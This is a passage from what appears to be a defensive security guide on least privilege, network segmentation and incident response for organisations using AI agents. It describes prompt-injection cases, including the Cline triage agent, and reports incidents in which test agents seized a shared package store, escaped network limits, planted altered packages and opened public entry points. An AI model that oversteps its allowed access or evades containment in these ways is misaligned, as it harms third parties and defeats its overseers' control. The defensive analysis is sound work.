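The results belong on the map of attack paths, where each newly found power over another account becomes an arrow.

### From web developer to administrator

The packaging manufacturer rents cloud servers for its ordering website. Its web developer can use a building service to set up whatever a template describes, such as a server and some storage. The service needs its own permissions to do this, so the developer can also assign it a role. Neither permission looks dangerous, but the administrator who set up the account didn't know which role the developer would need and allowed all of them, including one with full administrator rights.

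An intruder who controls the developer's account writes a template with a single change, which makes the developer an administrator. The intruder submits the template and hands the service the powerful role. Both checks pass because the developer is allowed to submit templates and hand over roles. The service then makes the change, because the role it is using may alter anyone's permissions. The developer's account had no permission to make this change directly, and the intruder didn't need a software flaw.

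Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns about the same problem with the example of Alice, who isn't allowed to use a storage service but can pass a role to another service, which then uses the storage for her. In most cases, AWS advises against letting an account pass every role. The manufacturer can prevent the problem by letting the developer pass only the one role they need. Datadog's detection rule *User with privilege escalation by actions 'cloudformation:CreateStack' and 'iam:PassRole'* rates this pair of permissions as "medium" severity, although it can lead to control of the whole cloud account.

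Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) found that in 18% of organisations, AWS's AI services could assume roles with seriously excessive permissions. Tenable sells cloud security, but a company can check its own roles without buying anything.

### Trimming the surplus

Most accounts have far more permissions than they use. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) covers 2.4 million workers with 3.6 billion permissions, an average of 1,500 each. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), which presents the same study, reports that workers used 4% of these permissions over 90 days, or about 60 each. The study also found that 31% of workers could change or delete sensitive data.

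Cyera and Oso both sell products that control access, so they benefit from reporting a large surplus. Other vendors report similar figures. Sonrai Security's *Why 92% of Cloud Permissions Are Never Used* gives its estimate in the title, and Microsoft's older *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* estimated that only 1% of permissions were used. The companies probably count permissions differently, and a permission that nobody used for three months may still be necessary. But even if half of the unused permissions were necessary, the surplus would still be large.

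To find excess permissions, a company compares the permissions each account holds with those it has used, according to the logs. It starts with the accounts that have the broadest effective permissions, such as the small company's backup account. Whoever is responsible for an account confirms what it needs, and the company removes the rest.

Some permissions are necessary but rarely used, and these can be granted temporarily. For example, an administrator may need permission to restore a server from backup for only two hours a month. The administrator requests the permission, a colleague approves it, and the system withdraws it two hours later. A month has about 730 hours, so an intruder who steals the administrator's credential at a random moment has roughly a 1 in 365 chance of finding the permission active. An intruder who can wait for the next approval has much better odds, and one who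 can approve requests can activate the permission immediately.

Reading and changing should also be separate permissions. An employee who checks stock levels doesn't need to edit them, and a program that downloads source code rarely needs to alter it. The repository key stolen at Hugging Face allowed both. Read access still needs limits, because an attacker can steal a customer list or a password just by reading it.

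Finally, the company can refuse certain requests regardless of an account's permissions. For example, a cluster can reject any container that requests access to its node's entire disk. In AWS, a permissions boundary limits what a role may do, even if someone later attaches a more generous policy. These rules also protect against administrators' mistakes, but they need to cover everyone. Kubernetes has a built-in group whose members bypass every permission check, even after their roles are removed, so the company should keep that group empty.

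### How trimming goes wrong

Removing permissions that look unused can break programs that rarely need them. Suppose the packaging manufacturer has a stocktaking program that needs to write to the accounts database once a year, on 31 December. A review of 90 days of logs has only about a one in four chance of including that date. In October the permission looks unused, so the security manager removes it, and the program fails on 31 December.

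The program fails on New Year's Eve. The administrator on call doesn't know which permission is missing, so they give the program's account administrator rights. The stocktaking finishes, but the account still has those rights the following December, which leaves it with more permissions than it had before the review.

The manufacturer could have avoided this by checking thirteen months of logs, asking the finance department, or running the new rule in a trial mode that records what it would block. The emergency fix should also have had an end date that the system enforced, because a note to remove the access later is easy to forget.

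Permissions also grow back without an emergency. Sonrai Security blames roles copied from older ones, access left over from finished projects, and generous access granted at launch, when nobody knows exactly what a program will need. Some permissions expand without anyone editing them. In Kubernetes, permission for "all resources" includes types of resource added later, and a new user with a deleted user's name can inherit the deleted user's rights. A single clean-up therefore won't last, so the company needs to repeat the comparison every few months.

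### Why an AI agent takes orders from strangers

Trimming the permissions of the small company's email agent is not enough, because a stranger can influence how the agent uses even the permissions its job requires.

A conventional database can keep instructions separate from data. If a customer types a database command into a form that asks for their name, well-written software stores the command as text instead of running it. Language models have no equivalent protection, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A model receives the company's instructions and the customer's email as a single sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between the two. A job applicant could hide a line in a CV telling a screening model to approve the application, and the model might follow it. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues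 (2026) call this failure "instruction boundary collapse" in *LLM agents security duality*.

Developers can reduce the risk by marking outside text as data or training models to prioritize the developer's instructions. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, doubts that these measures will ever eliminate the risk. He also warns against relying on filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword a message endlessly.

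Recent evidence supports this caution. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a test of AI agents on realistic office tasks, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, but Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools to target AI agents this way.

Security engineers have long called the underlying problem the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone tricks a program with more authority than they have into using that authority for them. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whose request it is carrying out. But David C describes a language model as "inherently confusable", because it can't reliably tell whose instruction it is following.

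Suppose a company lets its email agent read the file server and edit the website's code. The network has no route from the internet to the file server, or from the file server to the website. But an outsider can email the agent and ask it to find a contract and publish the text on a web page. If the agent complies, its own permissions let it copy the contract from the file server to the website. A map of attack paths therefore needs arrows from everyone who can write something the agent reads to everything its tools can change or disclose.

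### The Cline release

In December 2025 Cline, which makes an AI programming tool, began using Anthropic's Claude as an agent to sort bug reports posted on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Anyone with a GitHub account could post a report, and the agent could run commands on the temporary machine where it worked. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the agent could read the company's code and edit bug reports but could not change the code.

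The agent could in effect do much more than its permissions allowed, because its machine shared a cache, a store of files for reuse, with the program that prepared Cline's nightly releases. That program trusted the cached files and had access to the credentials for publishing Cline's software. A stranger who hijacked the agent could therefore tamper with the cache and obtain those credentials, although the agent had no permission to read them.

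The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026, but Cline didn't act until Khan made it public 39 days later. Cline then removed the agent within half an hour and started replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong one. On 17 February somebody used the credential Cline should have deleted to publish an altered version of its command-line tool.

The altered version stayed available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites about 4,000 downloads, though some may not have led to an installation. The altered version also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that Cline's users hadn't asked for. Cline found no malicious code and no sign that anyone had accessed user data.

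Cline's report leaves little doubt that the weakness existed and that a thief misused the credential. It is less certain how the thief got the credential, since the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* states only that the thief "reportedly" exploited the agent.

Cline has since stopped using the shared cache for anything that handles publishing credentials, and it will give any future automation of this kind read-only access and no ability to run commands. Either change would have blocked this route. Cline also concluded that letting an agent run commands while it reads strangers' messages amounts to letting every GitHub user run them. A company can check its own agents by asking whether it would give each of their tools to the people whose messages they read.

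### Whose rights should an agent have?

An organisation can give an agent its user's full rights, a separate identity with fixed rights, or only the rights that the current task needs.

| Arrangement | What a hijacked agent can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user's full rights | Anything the user may do | The agent gains powers that the user has forgotten about |
| Its own identity with fixed rights | Anything that any of its tasks requires | Users can get the agent to do things they may not do themselves |
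| Rights for each task | Only what the current task requires | Something has to decide correctly what the task requires |

The first arrangement is the easiest to set up because the agent works through an employee's account. The agent would typically inherit 1,500 permissions, according to figures from Cyera and Oso, of which the employee had recently used about 60. Oso argues that agents will use the idle ones. Oso has a commercial interest in this prediction, but the agents at Hugging Face did try whatever access they found.

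A separate identity keeps the agent's actions distinct in the log and can have a much shorter list of permissions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber agency, wrote with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends one for every agent. It also shows how a user can get an agent to do something the user isn't permitted to do. In one scenario, an organisation lets an agent write to any part of its computers' file systems so that it can install updates. An employee outside the IT group asks it to install an update and clear the firewall's logs. The employee has no permission to delete the logs, but the agent does, so it deletes them.

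Granting rights for each task would prevent this, because installing an update doesn't require permission to delete logs. David C recommends that when a model processes information from somebody, its privileges drop to that person's level, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, the small company's email agent could look up only the record of the customer whose message it is answering. If the company has 3,000 customers, a hijacked agent would then expose one record instead of 3,000. The company's ordinary software has to set this limit before the model sees the message, or the message could influence it. The software also needs better proof of the customer's identity than an email address, which is easy to forge.

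The second and third arrangements work well together, with the agent keeping its own identity and receiving narrower rights for each task. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends checking permissions at every request, not just when the agent starts, and preventing agents from changing their own privileges.

Deciding what a task requires is harder when an agent plans its own work. In the draft NIST paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions. They also ask how a person should delegate authority to an agent, and whether someone authorized to see several pieces of data separately may also see what an agent concludes from combining them.

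NIST plans to test existing standards on these problems, including OAuth, which lets a program act for a user with limited rights. The project would produce a practical guide with an example built from commercial products, but it would not initially cover outside agents from untrusted sources. NIST received more than 600 formal responses to the paper, according to the notice for a November talk by a co-author (Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). The talk was about feedback and next steps, so companies deploying agents now will have to make these decisions without a finished guide. According to the consultancy IDMWORKS, NIST also launched a broader AI Agent Standards Initiative in February, which includes research into how agents prove their identity.

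### Valid rights, wrong purpose

A common objection to using zero trust for AI agents is that it checks identity and not intent. Suppose an attacker's email gets the small company's agent to look up a customer's address. The request passes every check because it comes from the right account, on the right machine, during working hours, and the agent has made thousands like it.

The objection is correct, but it applies just as well to people. Access controls have always limited people's actions without establishing their motives. Philip Cummings, for example, passed every check while stealing credit reports for a crime ring.

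Booth and colleagues raise the question of how an agent might convey its intent. Asking the agent to state its purpose would not help much, because a misled agent could honestly describe a harmful request as part of its job. Software can compare each request with a task the company set beforehand, which shows whether the request fits the task but not whether the agent's reasons are good.

Narrow permissions help because they work whatever the agent is trying to do. If the email agent has no tool for changing bank details, no email can make it change them. Narrow permissions also help when an agent exceeds its task without an attacker's involvement. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had approved neither action, and the assistant couldn't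 restore the other customer's place. If the booking system had let each customer change only their own bookings, the assistant couldn't have removed the other customer.

Narrow permissions can't prevent misuse of a power the job requires. An agent that answers customers has to be able to send messages, so an attacker may get it to send a false one.

Dividing the tools between two agents can reduce this remaining risk. The first agent reads the customer's email but can't change anything. It passes an order number and one of five request types to the second agent, which can act but never sees the email. An attacker's instructions don't fit into an order number, so they can't reach the second agent. The attacker might still get the first agent to pass on the wrong order number, and the separation fails if the company also lets that agent pass on a free-text summary. Some jobs, such as negotiating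 with a supplier, are hard to reduce to a few fixed fields.

Human approval can stop a harmful action that an agent's permissions allow. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends requiring it for actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as deleting important records, and says the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when it is required. The reviewer needs to see the exact action, because an agent that has been tricked may also describe it misleadingly.

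Approval works only if the reviewer pays attention. If the email agent sends 120 replies a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, someone has to spend an hour a day approving messages that are almost always fine, and will probably stop reading them carefully. Checking four large refunds a day is much more realistic. For moderately risky actions, the guidance suggests approval by several agents instead. That takes less staff time, but the same message may deceive every copy of a model, so a second agent is more useful if it sees the proposed action but not the email.

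The guidance doesn't measure how much any of these controls reduces successful attacks. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An email agent with access to every customer's record may not meet that standard. David C leaves more room for judgement, but says a language model may be the wrong tool if the system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

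## Dividing the network into segments

Permissions limit what an account can do on a system, but some attacks don't need an account. If the payroll software has a flaw that lets people in without a password, an intruder can exploit it from any machine that can connect to the payroll server. Segmentation blocks such connections unless a rule allows them. An intruder on a laptop with no route to the payroll server cannot exploit the server's flaws from there, even unpublished ones.

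*Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy* (Basta, Ikram and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a flaw in Windows file sharing that let attackers run commands on other machines. If the rules allow only database queries to a database server, nobody can connect to its file-sharing service, whether or not the company has installed the update that fixes the flaw. This protection matters more now that the strongest agents can find such flaws themselves, as they did in Zero Energy.

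### Where to put the rules

The oldest method gives each part of the network its own subnet and puts a firewall between the subnets. The packaging manufacturer could put its 18 printers on one subnet and its servers on another, with a rule that lets only the print server connect to the printers. It can often do this with equipment it already owns. The method also suits printers, cameras and machine controllers, which usually can't run security software. But traffic between machines on the same subnet normally doesn't pass through the firewall, so an intruder on one printer can still connect to the other 17.

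Firewall rules on each machine can block connections within a segment, such as those between laptops at neighboring desks, and they still apply when someone takes a laptop home. An intruder with administrator rights on a laptop can switch off its firewall, but the payroll server's own firewall will still refuse the connection, so the rules on incoming connections at the destination are the most important. The company has to manage rules on every machine, and *Micro-Segmentation Anomaly Detection in Zero-Trust Software-Defined Network Fabrics* (2026) notes that early software for this isolated systems well but put a heavy load on them. For virtual machines, the software that runs them can apply the rules from outside, where an intruder inside the virtual machine can't easily change them.

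Both methods usually identify machines by address, which works badly in the cloud because each new container may have a different address. Rules based on workload identity specify the program instead. For example, a rule might let the ordering website query the orders database. The website's program presents a certificate, and software in front of the database checks it before allowing the connection. Microsegmentation, which gives each workload its own segment, can use these rules or the rules on each machine.

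How a company writes its rules also affects how much work they take to maintain. *An Explainable Federated Framework for Zero Trust Micro-Segmentation in IIoT Networks* (2026) distinguishes rules written for addresses, for groups and for labels. If five web servers need to query four databases, a company that writes rules for individual addresses needs 20 of them, plus four more for a sixth web server. With labels, one rule lets anything labelled "web" query anything labelled "database", and the sixth server needs only a label. But anyone who can change labels can then change what a machine may connect to.

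| Method | Cost | Precision | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subnets with firewalls between them | Low if existing equipment supports it | Groups of machines | Few rules, but they can go out of date when addresses change |
| Rules on each machine | Moderate, as every machine needs the software and settings | Individual machines and services | Many sets of rules, which need central management |
| Rules based on workload identity | High, as programs need certificates and may need changes | Individual programs | Little work when programs move, but identities and labels have to stay accurate |

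In its planning guide *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025), CISA makes a similar comparison, without prices or measurements, and expects most organisations to combine several methods. It warns that fine segments limit lateral movement better but are harder to build and maintain, while coarse ones need more monitoring. It also advises organisations to work out how an intruder could bypass each method, so they can monitor any route they can't block.

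The packaging manufacturer could put its printers, cameras and packing line on separate subnets, set rules on each laptop, and use workload identity for the ordering website. The sixty-person company can probably manage with subnets and the firewalls already on its machines. Its email agent should run on a machine that can connect only to the mail server, the customer database and the language model service.

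### The order of work

If the manufacturer blocked every connection it hadn't approved, it would probably stop something important that nobody had written down. CISA therefore recommends segmenting a few systems at a time, in four phases: choose the systems, find out what they depend on, decide the rules, and deploy them. The US National Security Agency's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) likewise puts a discovery phase before any implementation.

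The manufacturer starts by recording which machines connect to each other, and on which ports, for at least a month. The record may include connections the machines don't need, such as a forgotten server's nightly queries to the accounts database, or connections made by an intruder. Turning the whole record into rules would approve these too. So whoever is responsible for each system has to confirm the list and add rare connections, such as those for the stocktaking program that runs on 31 December.

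Next, the manufacturer groups its systems by function. At the two organisations that Basta and colleagues studied, many applications had a web server, an application server and a database. Staff could connect to the web server, the web server to the application server, and the application server to the database. An intruder on a laptop would have to take over both servers before connecting to the database. If the manufacturer grouped its machines by floor or building instead, the finance laptops might share a segment with the warehouse cameras.

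The first systems to protect are management interfaces and backups. Only the manufacturer's two administrators need the nine login pages that the sales laptop could open. The new rule accepts connections to these pages only from two workstations that the administrators don't use for email or browsing.

The backup server accepts connections from the other servers on only one port, which they use to send their backups, and it can't open connections to them. An intruder who takes over the backup server can't use it to connect to the rest of the network, and ransomware on an ordinary server can't reach the page for deleting backups.

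CISA suggests that beginners start with whatever is easiest to segment and leave the most critical systems until they have more experience. One agency it worked with first separated broad areas, such as servers and users, and then chose an easy system for its first fine-grained segment. Management interfaces are critical, but it makes sense to segment them early because only a few people need to connect to them.

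The manufacturer then runs the new rules in logging mode, which allows every connection but records the ones the rules would have blocked. Suppose the log shows that the warehouse's label printers get addresses from the orders database. Nobody had mentioned this connection, and blocking it would have stopped deliveries. The manufacturer changes the rules to allow it, has a few people in each department test them, and keeps a quick way to undo them. The trial should include at least one month-end, when the finance department's programs run tasks they don't run on other days.

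When the log contains only connections that the company wants to block, the company switches the rules to deny by default, so any connection that no rule allows fails. The packing line needs a firewall in front of it because its controllers can't enforce rules themselves. CISA recommends limiting traffic both to and from such equipment, because it may have little protection and an intruder could also use it to attack the office.

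### Direct and indirect reachability

Counting the allowed connections between the manufacturer's 200 machines is a simple way to measure the benefit of segmentation. In a flat network, each machine can connect to the other 199, so there are 200 × 199 = 39,800 possible connections. Each direction counts separately because a rule can let a laptop connect to a server without letting the server connect to the laptop.

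If the company divides the machines into ten closed segments of 20, each machine can connect to only 19 others. This leaves 200 × 19 = 3,800 pairs, or 9.5% of the original number. In general, dividing a large network into *k* equal closed segments leaves roughly 1/*k* of the pairs.

Segments of unequal size give a worse result. If the manufacturer puts each type of equipment in its own segment, the 130 laptops and desktops have 130 × 129 = 16,770 pairs. The other four segments bring the total to 18,064, or 45% of the flat network. Rules that stop these 130 computers from connecting to one another would reduce the total to 1,294 pairs, or 3%. The company can therefore remove more pairs with this one restriction than by creating several more segments for printers.

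Nobody could work in a fully closed segment, because staff need to log in, print and install software. Suppose the ten equal segments have one shared service, an internal system that many segments may use, with connections allowed in both directions between it and every machine. A laptop's direct reach rises only from 19 machines to 20. But an intruder who takes over the shared service can then connect to all 180 machines in the other segments, so every other machine is within two steps of the laptop.

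| Network | Direct reach from one laptop | Reach within two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 199 | 199 |
| Ten closed segments | 19 | 19 |
| Ten segments and one shared service | 20 | 200 |
| Ten segments and two shared services, each for five segments | 20 | 100 |
| Ten segments and one shared service that can't open connections | 20 | 20 |

The first shared service raises the share of pairs that can connect directly from 9.5% to only 10.4%, so this figure alone would make the network look well divided. The company also has to measure indirect reachability by following connections outwards from the laptop, as it did on the map of attack paths.

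Indirect reachability shows where an intruder could go, but not how likely they are to get there. To reach other systems through a shared service, they would first have to take it over. Login servers, package stores and backup servers therefore need stronger protection than most of the systems that use them.

Basta and colleagues found the same pattern at a university with 300 machines and a care organisation with 238. Microsegmentation reduced the number of pairs of machines that could connect directly by about 95% at both. But the number that could connect either directly or through other machines fell by only 5.6% at the university and 27.3% at the care organisation. Shared systems, including Active Directory and backup servers, were still connected to much of each network, and the university had more of them.

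The routes got longer, from one connection to an average of just over two. For the university, the researchers also used a vulnerability scan to model attack paths. They counted the shortest path between each possible starting point and each thing an attacker could gain. Microsegmentation cut the number of these paths from about 1.63 million to 3,455. The easiest paths still took only two steps, and their number fell only from 359 to 265. The modelled risk of a takeover fell by only 20% on average, because the machines still had the same software flaws.

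These results probably overstate the benefit. The comparison assumed that before microsegmentation every machine could connect to every other on every port, which may not have been true of either network. One of the four researchers worked for ditno, a company that sells microsegmentation. The paper's summary reports improvements of 60 to 90%, a range that leaves out the much smaller changes in indirect reachability and risk.

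An intruder also needs only one of the university's remaining 3,455 paths, and an agent can try many of them with little effort. The longer routes still help the defender, because the agent has to break into more systems along the way.

Neither this study nor Zero Energy shows how much segmentation slows an AI agent. Basta and colleagues modelled paths without running any attacks, and AISI did not run the same agent against one network with and without segments. Basta and colleagues found only one earlier attempt to measure microsegmentation's overall effect. It timed attackers in a simulated network, and they criticised it because the result depended on the attacker's skill. Agents are improving so quickly that a defender now needs to know how the result changes with skill.

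### The shared service at OpenAI

Before the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI ran each agent in its research environment in a separate container and controlled the container's network access separately. The workloads involved in the intrusion had no direct internet access, but they needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them a shared internal package store that could fetch packages from public sources.

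This design was reasonable, and safer than letting every container connect to public sources directly. But the containers could connect to the store, which could connect to the internet, so agents that were supposed to have no internet access were only two steps away from it.

In early July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the store. It rebuilt the store, removed the login that many agents had shared, and restricted the requests they could make. Tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again through a different flaw in the store. The next day, another agent tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network rules denied the request, and the agent then reached the internet through the store.

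The direct block worked, and OpenAI had fixed the flaw it knew about, but the indirect route remained. If the store had been unable to open connections to the internet, the agents would have needed another way out, even with full control of the store. Someone would then have had to bring in new packages by a separate route.

The containers also trusted whatever the store sent them. Agents put altered software in the store under a trusted name, so another machine requesting that software could have received the altered copy. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it. The possibility matters for the last row of the table, because even a shared service that can't open connections can send something harmful to machines that connect to it. Checking the publisher's signature on each package would help, as long as the store doesn't hold the signing key.

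After the intrusion, OpenAI removed the store from this environment and at first denied all outgoing connections. Its new design adds several layers of isolation:

- High-risk code runs in virtual machines, which separate it from the underlying computer.
- One set of network rules applies to each virtual machine, and a separate set applies to the cluster around it.
- High-risk workloads have no direct or indirect internet access, except through a service that supplies stored copies of web content where a task needs them.
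- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that these workloads can still use.
- Workloads and compromised services should not be able to change their own network boundaries.

The last measure addresses a problem that occurred on 19 July, after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended. Agents in another test gained administrator control of a cluster and created new public entry points, which may have exposed part of OpenAI's environment to the internet. Segmentation gives little protection if an intruder inside a segment can rewrite its rules.

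The layers also have to be independent. Suppose each of the two sets of network rules has a 5% chance of failing against a capable agent. If the failures are independent, both will fail 0.25% of the time. But if the same administrator account can edit both sets, an agent that steals that account's credential can get past both, and the second set adds almost no protection. The small company would have this problem if its administrator managed the edge firewall, the internal firewall and the rules on every laptop with one password.

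OpenAI's report describes what the new design should achieve but gives no results from testing it.

### Stolen keys, broad exceptions and old rules

Segmentation can also fail when an intruder joins a segment by posing as a legitimate member. At Hugging Face, only machines on the VPN could connect to the code repositories. That rule worked as intended, but an intruder had used a stolen key to connect an outside machine to the VPN. If the VPN had also checked for a certificate stored in the hardware of a company laptop, the stolen key would not have been enough. The VPN should be a segment of its own, where each user can connect only to the applications they need.

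Exceptions weaken segmentation gradually. Suppose a program on one sales laptop can't connect to a new server, so the administrator lets the whole sales segment connect to the whole server segment. If each segment has 20 machines, the rule opens 400 paths from a sales machine to a server when only one was needed. The administrator could have allowed just that laptop to connect to that server on the port the program uses, but finding the port takes time while a user waits for the fix.

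Some exceptions are deliberate. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute gave agents in a cyber test internet access because an attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used this access to act against real people, which was outside their task. The rules already let the agents out, so they didn't need to go through a shared service. AISI paused its riskiest tests and tightened its controls on internet access before resuming most of its work. A company that gives an agent web access for research can avoid a similar exception by allowing only the sites the task requires.

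Old rules are harder to notice because they cause no problems for staff. Suppose the manufacturer switches off a reporting server but keeps the rule that lets the server's address connect to the payroll database. Two years later, the network gives the same address to a meeting-room screen, which can now connect to the database. Each rule should therefore have an owner, a reason and an end date. If the logs show that nobody has used a rule for thirteen months, the company can test blocking the connections it allows, which is quick to undo, before deleting the rule.

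Even current, narrow rules can together create an unintended route. OpenAI warns that gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks. In March, the manufacturer might let its ordering website send sales figures to a new reporting server. In June, the finance department might let that server query the payroll database. Each rule has a good reason, and someone reviewing it alone would probably approve it, but together they create a route from a public website to the payroll data. The company should therefore recalculate which systems can reach each other indirectly before each new rule takes effect.

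## Detecting and isolating an intruder in time

Segmentation and narrow permissions slow an intruder down, but the company still has to notice the intrusion and end it. Detection time runs from when the intruder gains a foothold until the company knows about them. Response time runs from then until the company has isolated the intruder by cutting off the machines they control and cancelling the credentials they hold. The defence succeeds if detection and response together take less time than the intruder needs to reach the target.

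### An hour or a weekend

Suppose an intruder takes over the payroll clerk's laptop at a small company at 18:00 on a Friday and needs 10 hours to reach the backups. An alert pages the administrator at 18:15, and the administrator isolates the laptop at 19:00, nine hours before the intruder would have reached the backups.

Now suppose the same alert goes to an inbox that nobody reads until 09:00 on Monday. The administrator again needs 45 minutes, and isolates the intruder 63 hours and 45 minutes after the foothold. The intruder had already reached the backups at 04:00 on Saturday. Better detection software would not have helped, because the alert was equally prompt in both cases.

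A one-hour process also needs an early enough trigger. If the intruder does nothing suspicious until after the ninth hour, the administrator will be too late even with a pager.

Internal controls slow intruders down and give defenders more chances to catch them. If segmentation forces an intruder to take over one more server, and that takes three hours, a 10-hour attack becomes a 13-hour one. The extra server is also another place to detect them. Suppose each system they break into has a 40% chance of producing an alert that somebody acts on, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such alert is 64% with two systems and 87% with four. Narrow permissions have a similar effect, since an intruder whose first account can't read any useful secrets has to find another account.

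### How fast intruders move

Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a real ransomware attack in which the attacker used several AI agents to breach an enterprise in less than 10 hours. The agents got in through a public service and searched the company's source code for tokens and passwords. Some of these gave access to the company's secrets manager, which held administrator credentials. The attacker then took keys to the company's cloud accounts and used the company's own AI services for further work. The attacker also tried to plant a back door in the templates for the company's cloud systems, but rules protecting the main version of the code blocked the change.

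None of this required a new software flaw. Unit 42 estimates that human teams would have needed about two weeks, though no human team attacked the same network for comparison. Two weeks is about 34 times as long as ten hours, but ten eight-hour working days contain only eight times as many hours. Much of the gain may therefore come from working through the night, though only the elapsed time matters to the defender.

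Other intrusions by agents took longer. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) gives figures from Dekel and Fakterman's study of more than ten campaigns between July and September 2026. Attackers gained access through a vulnerable web application, then handed that access to an agent. One agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity over two days, an average of one every 10.5 seconds. With a person at the controls, the median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds. Another campaign lasted 12 days and ran more than 8,000 commands, which gave the victim many chances to notice it.

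Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes attacks that used Cairn, an open-source agent framework. According to EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026), attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations and gained access to or obtained data from 10. These figures don't give a reliable success rate, because the researchers couldn't match every operation to a target.

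Unit 42 learned about a July campaign against more than 400 targets partly because the attackers' agent accidentally exposed their files to the internet, as IT Brew reported. More careful attackers are probably missing from the published cases.

The security companies CrowdStrike (2026) and Mandiant publish much shorter times, but they stop the clock at different points.

| Figure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Cases |
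|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 hours (Unit 42) | Break-in | Control of administrator credentials and cloud AI services | One ransomware attack |
| 29 minutes, average (CrowdStrike) | First access | Move to another machine | Financially motivated criminals, 2025 |
| 22 seconds, median (Mandiant) | First access | One group hands its access to another | Investigations in 2025 that involved a hand-off |
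| 14 days, median (Mandiant) | First access | Detection | Investigations in 2025 |

The 29-minute figure is the average of what the industry calls breakout time, which IBTimes UK's *Cyberattack Breakout in Just 27 Seconds* explains is how long an intruder takes to move from the first machine to another. The 27 seconds in the headline is the fastest case. If a company needed an hour to respond, a typical criminal would already be on a second machine when the administrator isolated the first. The administrator may still save the backups, but has to check where else the laptop's account has logged in.

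The 22-second median measures how quickly one group hands over to another, so it is a poor guide to how fast intruders move through a network. In 2022 the median hand-off took more than eight hours. It is shorter now because the first group often installs the second group's software during the break-in, which leaves almost nothing to hand over. Help Net Security reports that this division of labour appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations.

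Neither figure isolates the effect of AI. Mandiant attributes most 2025 breaches to ordinary human and system failures rather than directly to AI. CrowdStrike gives AI a larger role. Its August 2026 report is difficult to compare with earlier editions because, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026), it began to count automated attacks alongside those that people conduct by hand.

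All these firms sell defences and benefit from alarming figures. Their data also come from their own investigations and customers, not a random sample of companies. The figures are still useful for setting targets. The company should be able to cut off one laptop within minutes and finish a wider response within a few hours, at any time of the week.

### Two alerts that came in time

On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about a port sweep, a scan for open services. Responders traced it to a test of the models' hacking ability. They also saw that agents were using the shared package store to pass messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

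Their explanation was partly correct, since the sweep did come from an authorised test. But the agents were doing things that nobody had authorised, and they had gained administrator control of the store the day before. OpenAI discovered this on 5 July, after the agents' activity had overloaded the store and responders were trying to restore it. Even then, the incident response leaders didn't understand why the messages between agents mattered.

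Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the intrusion at Hugging Face, because the agents later escaped through a different flaw. But it would have given OpenAI two weeks to find out what the agents were doing before Hugging Face's systems disclosed the first production credential.

OpenAI has since changed the default. Its monitors examine the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI believes the current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But that estimate was made in hindsight, and the system may not work as well in the next incident. A company also can't read the reasoning of an attacker's agent.

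At Hugging Face, a language model helped sort security alerts, and the links between them revealed the intrusion. The failure was in the response that followed. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* credits the company's software with detecting the attack and recommends clearer escalation paths and regular drills. The agents did most of their damage over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day.

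The disclosure doesn't say when the first alert appeared, so it is unclear how much of the intrusion could have been prevented by paging someone sooner. But both companies had detection in place, which is the difficult part, and then lost time making a decision or notifying someone. The small company can fix its notification problem cheaply by choosing which alerts trigger a phone call, who answers at 03:00, and who is called next if that person doesn't answer.

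### What an automated insider looks like

An agent that explores a network by trial and error leaves traces that a careful person might avoid leaving. Elastic, which sells detection software, lists several of the following signals in its analysis of the Hugging Face intrusion.

| Signal | Why an agent produces it | Innocent causes |
|---|---|---|
| One machine tries to connect to many others | It needs to learn what is on the network | The company's own vulnerability scans |
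| A credential appears on a new machine or in a new country | It has stolen the credential and is using it elsewhere | A new laptop or a business trip |
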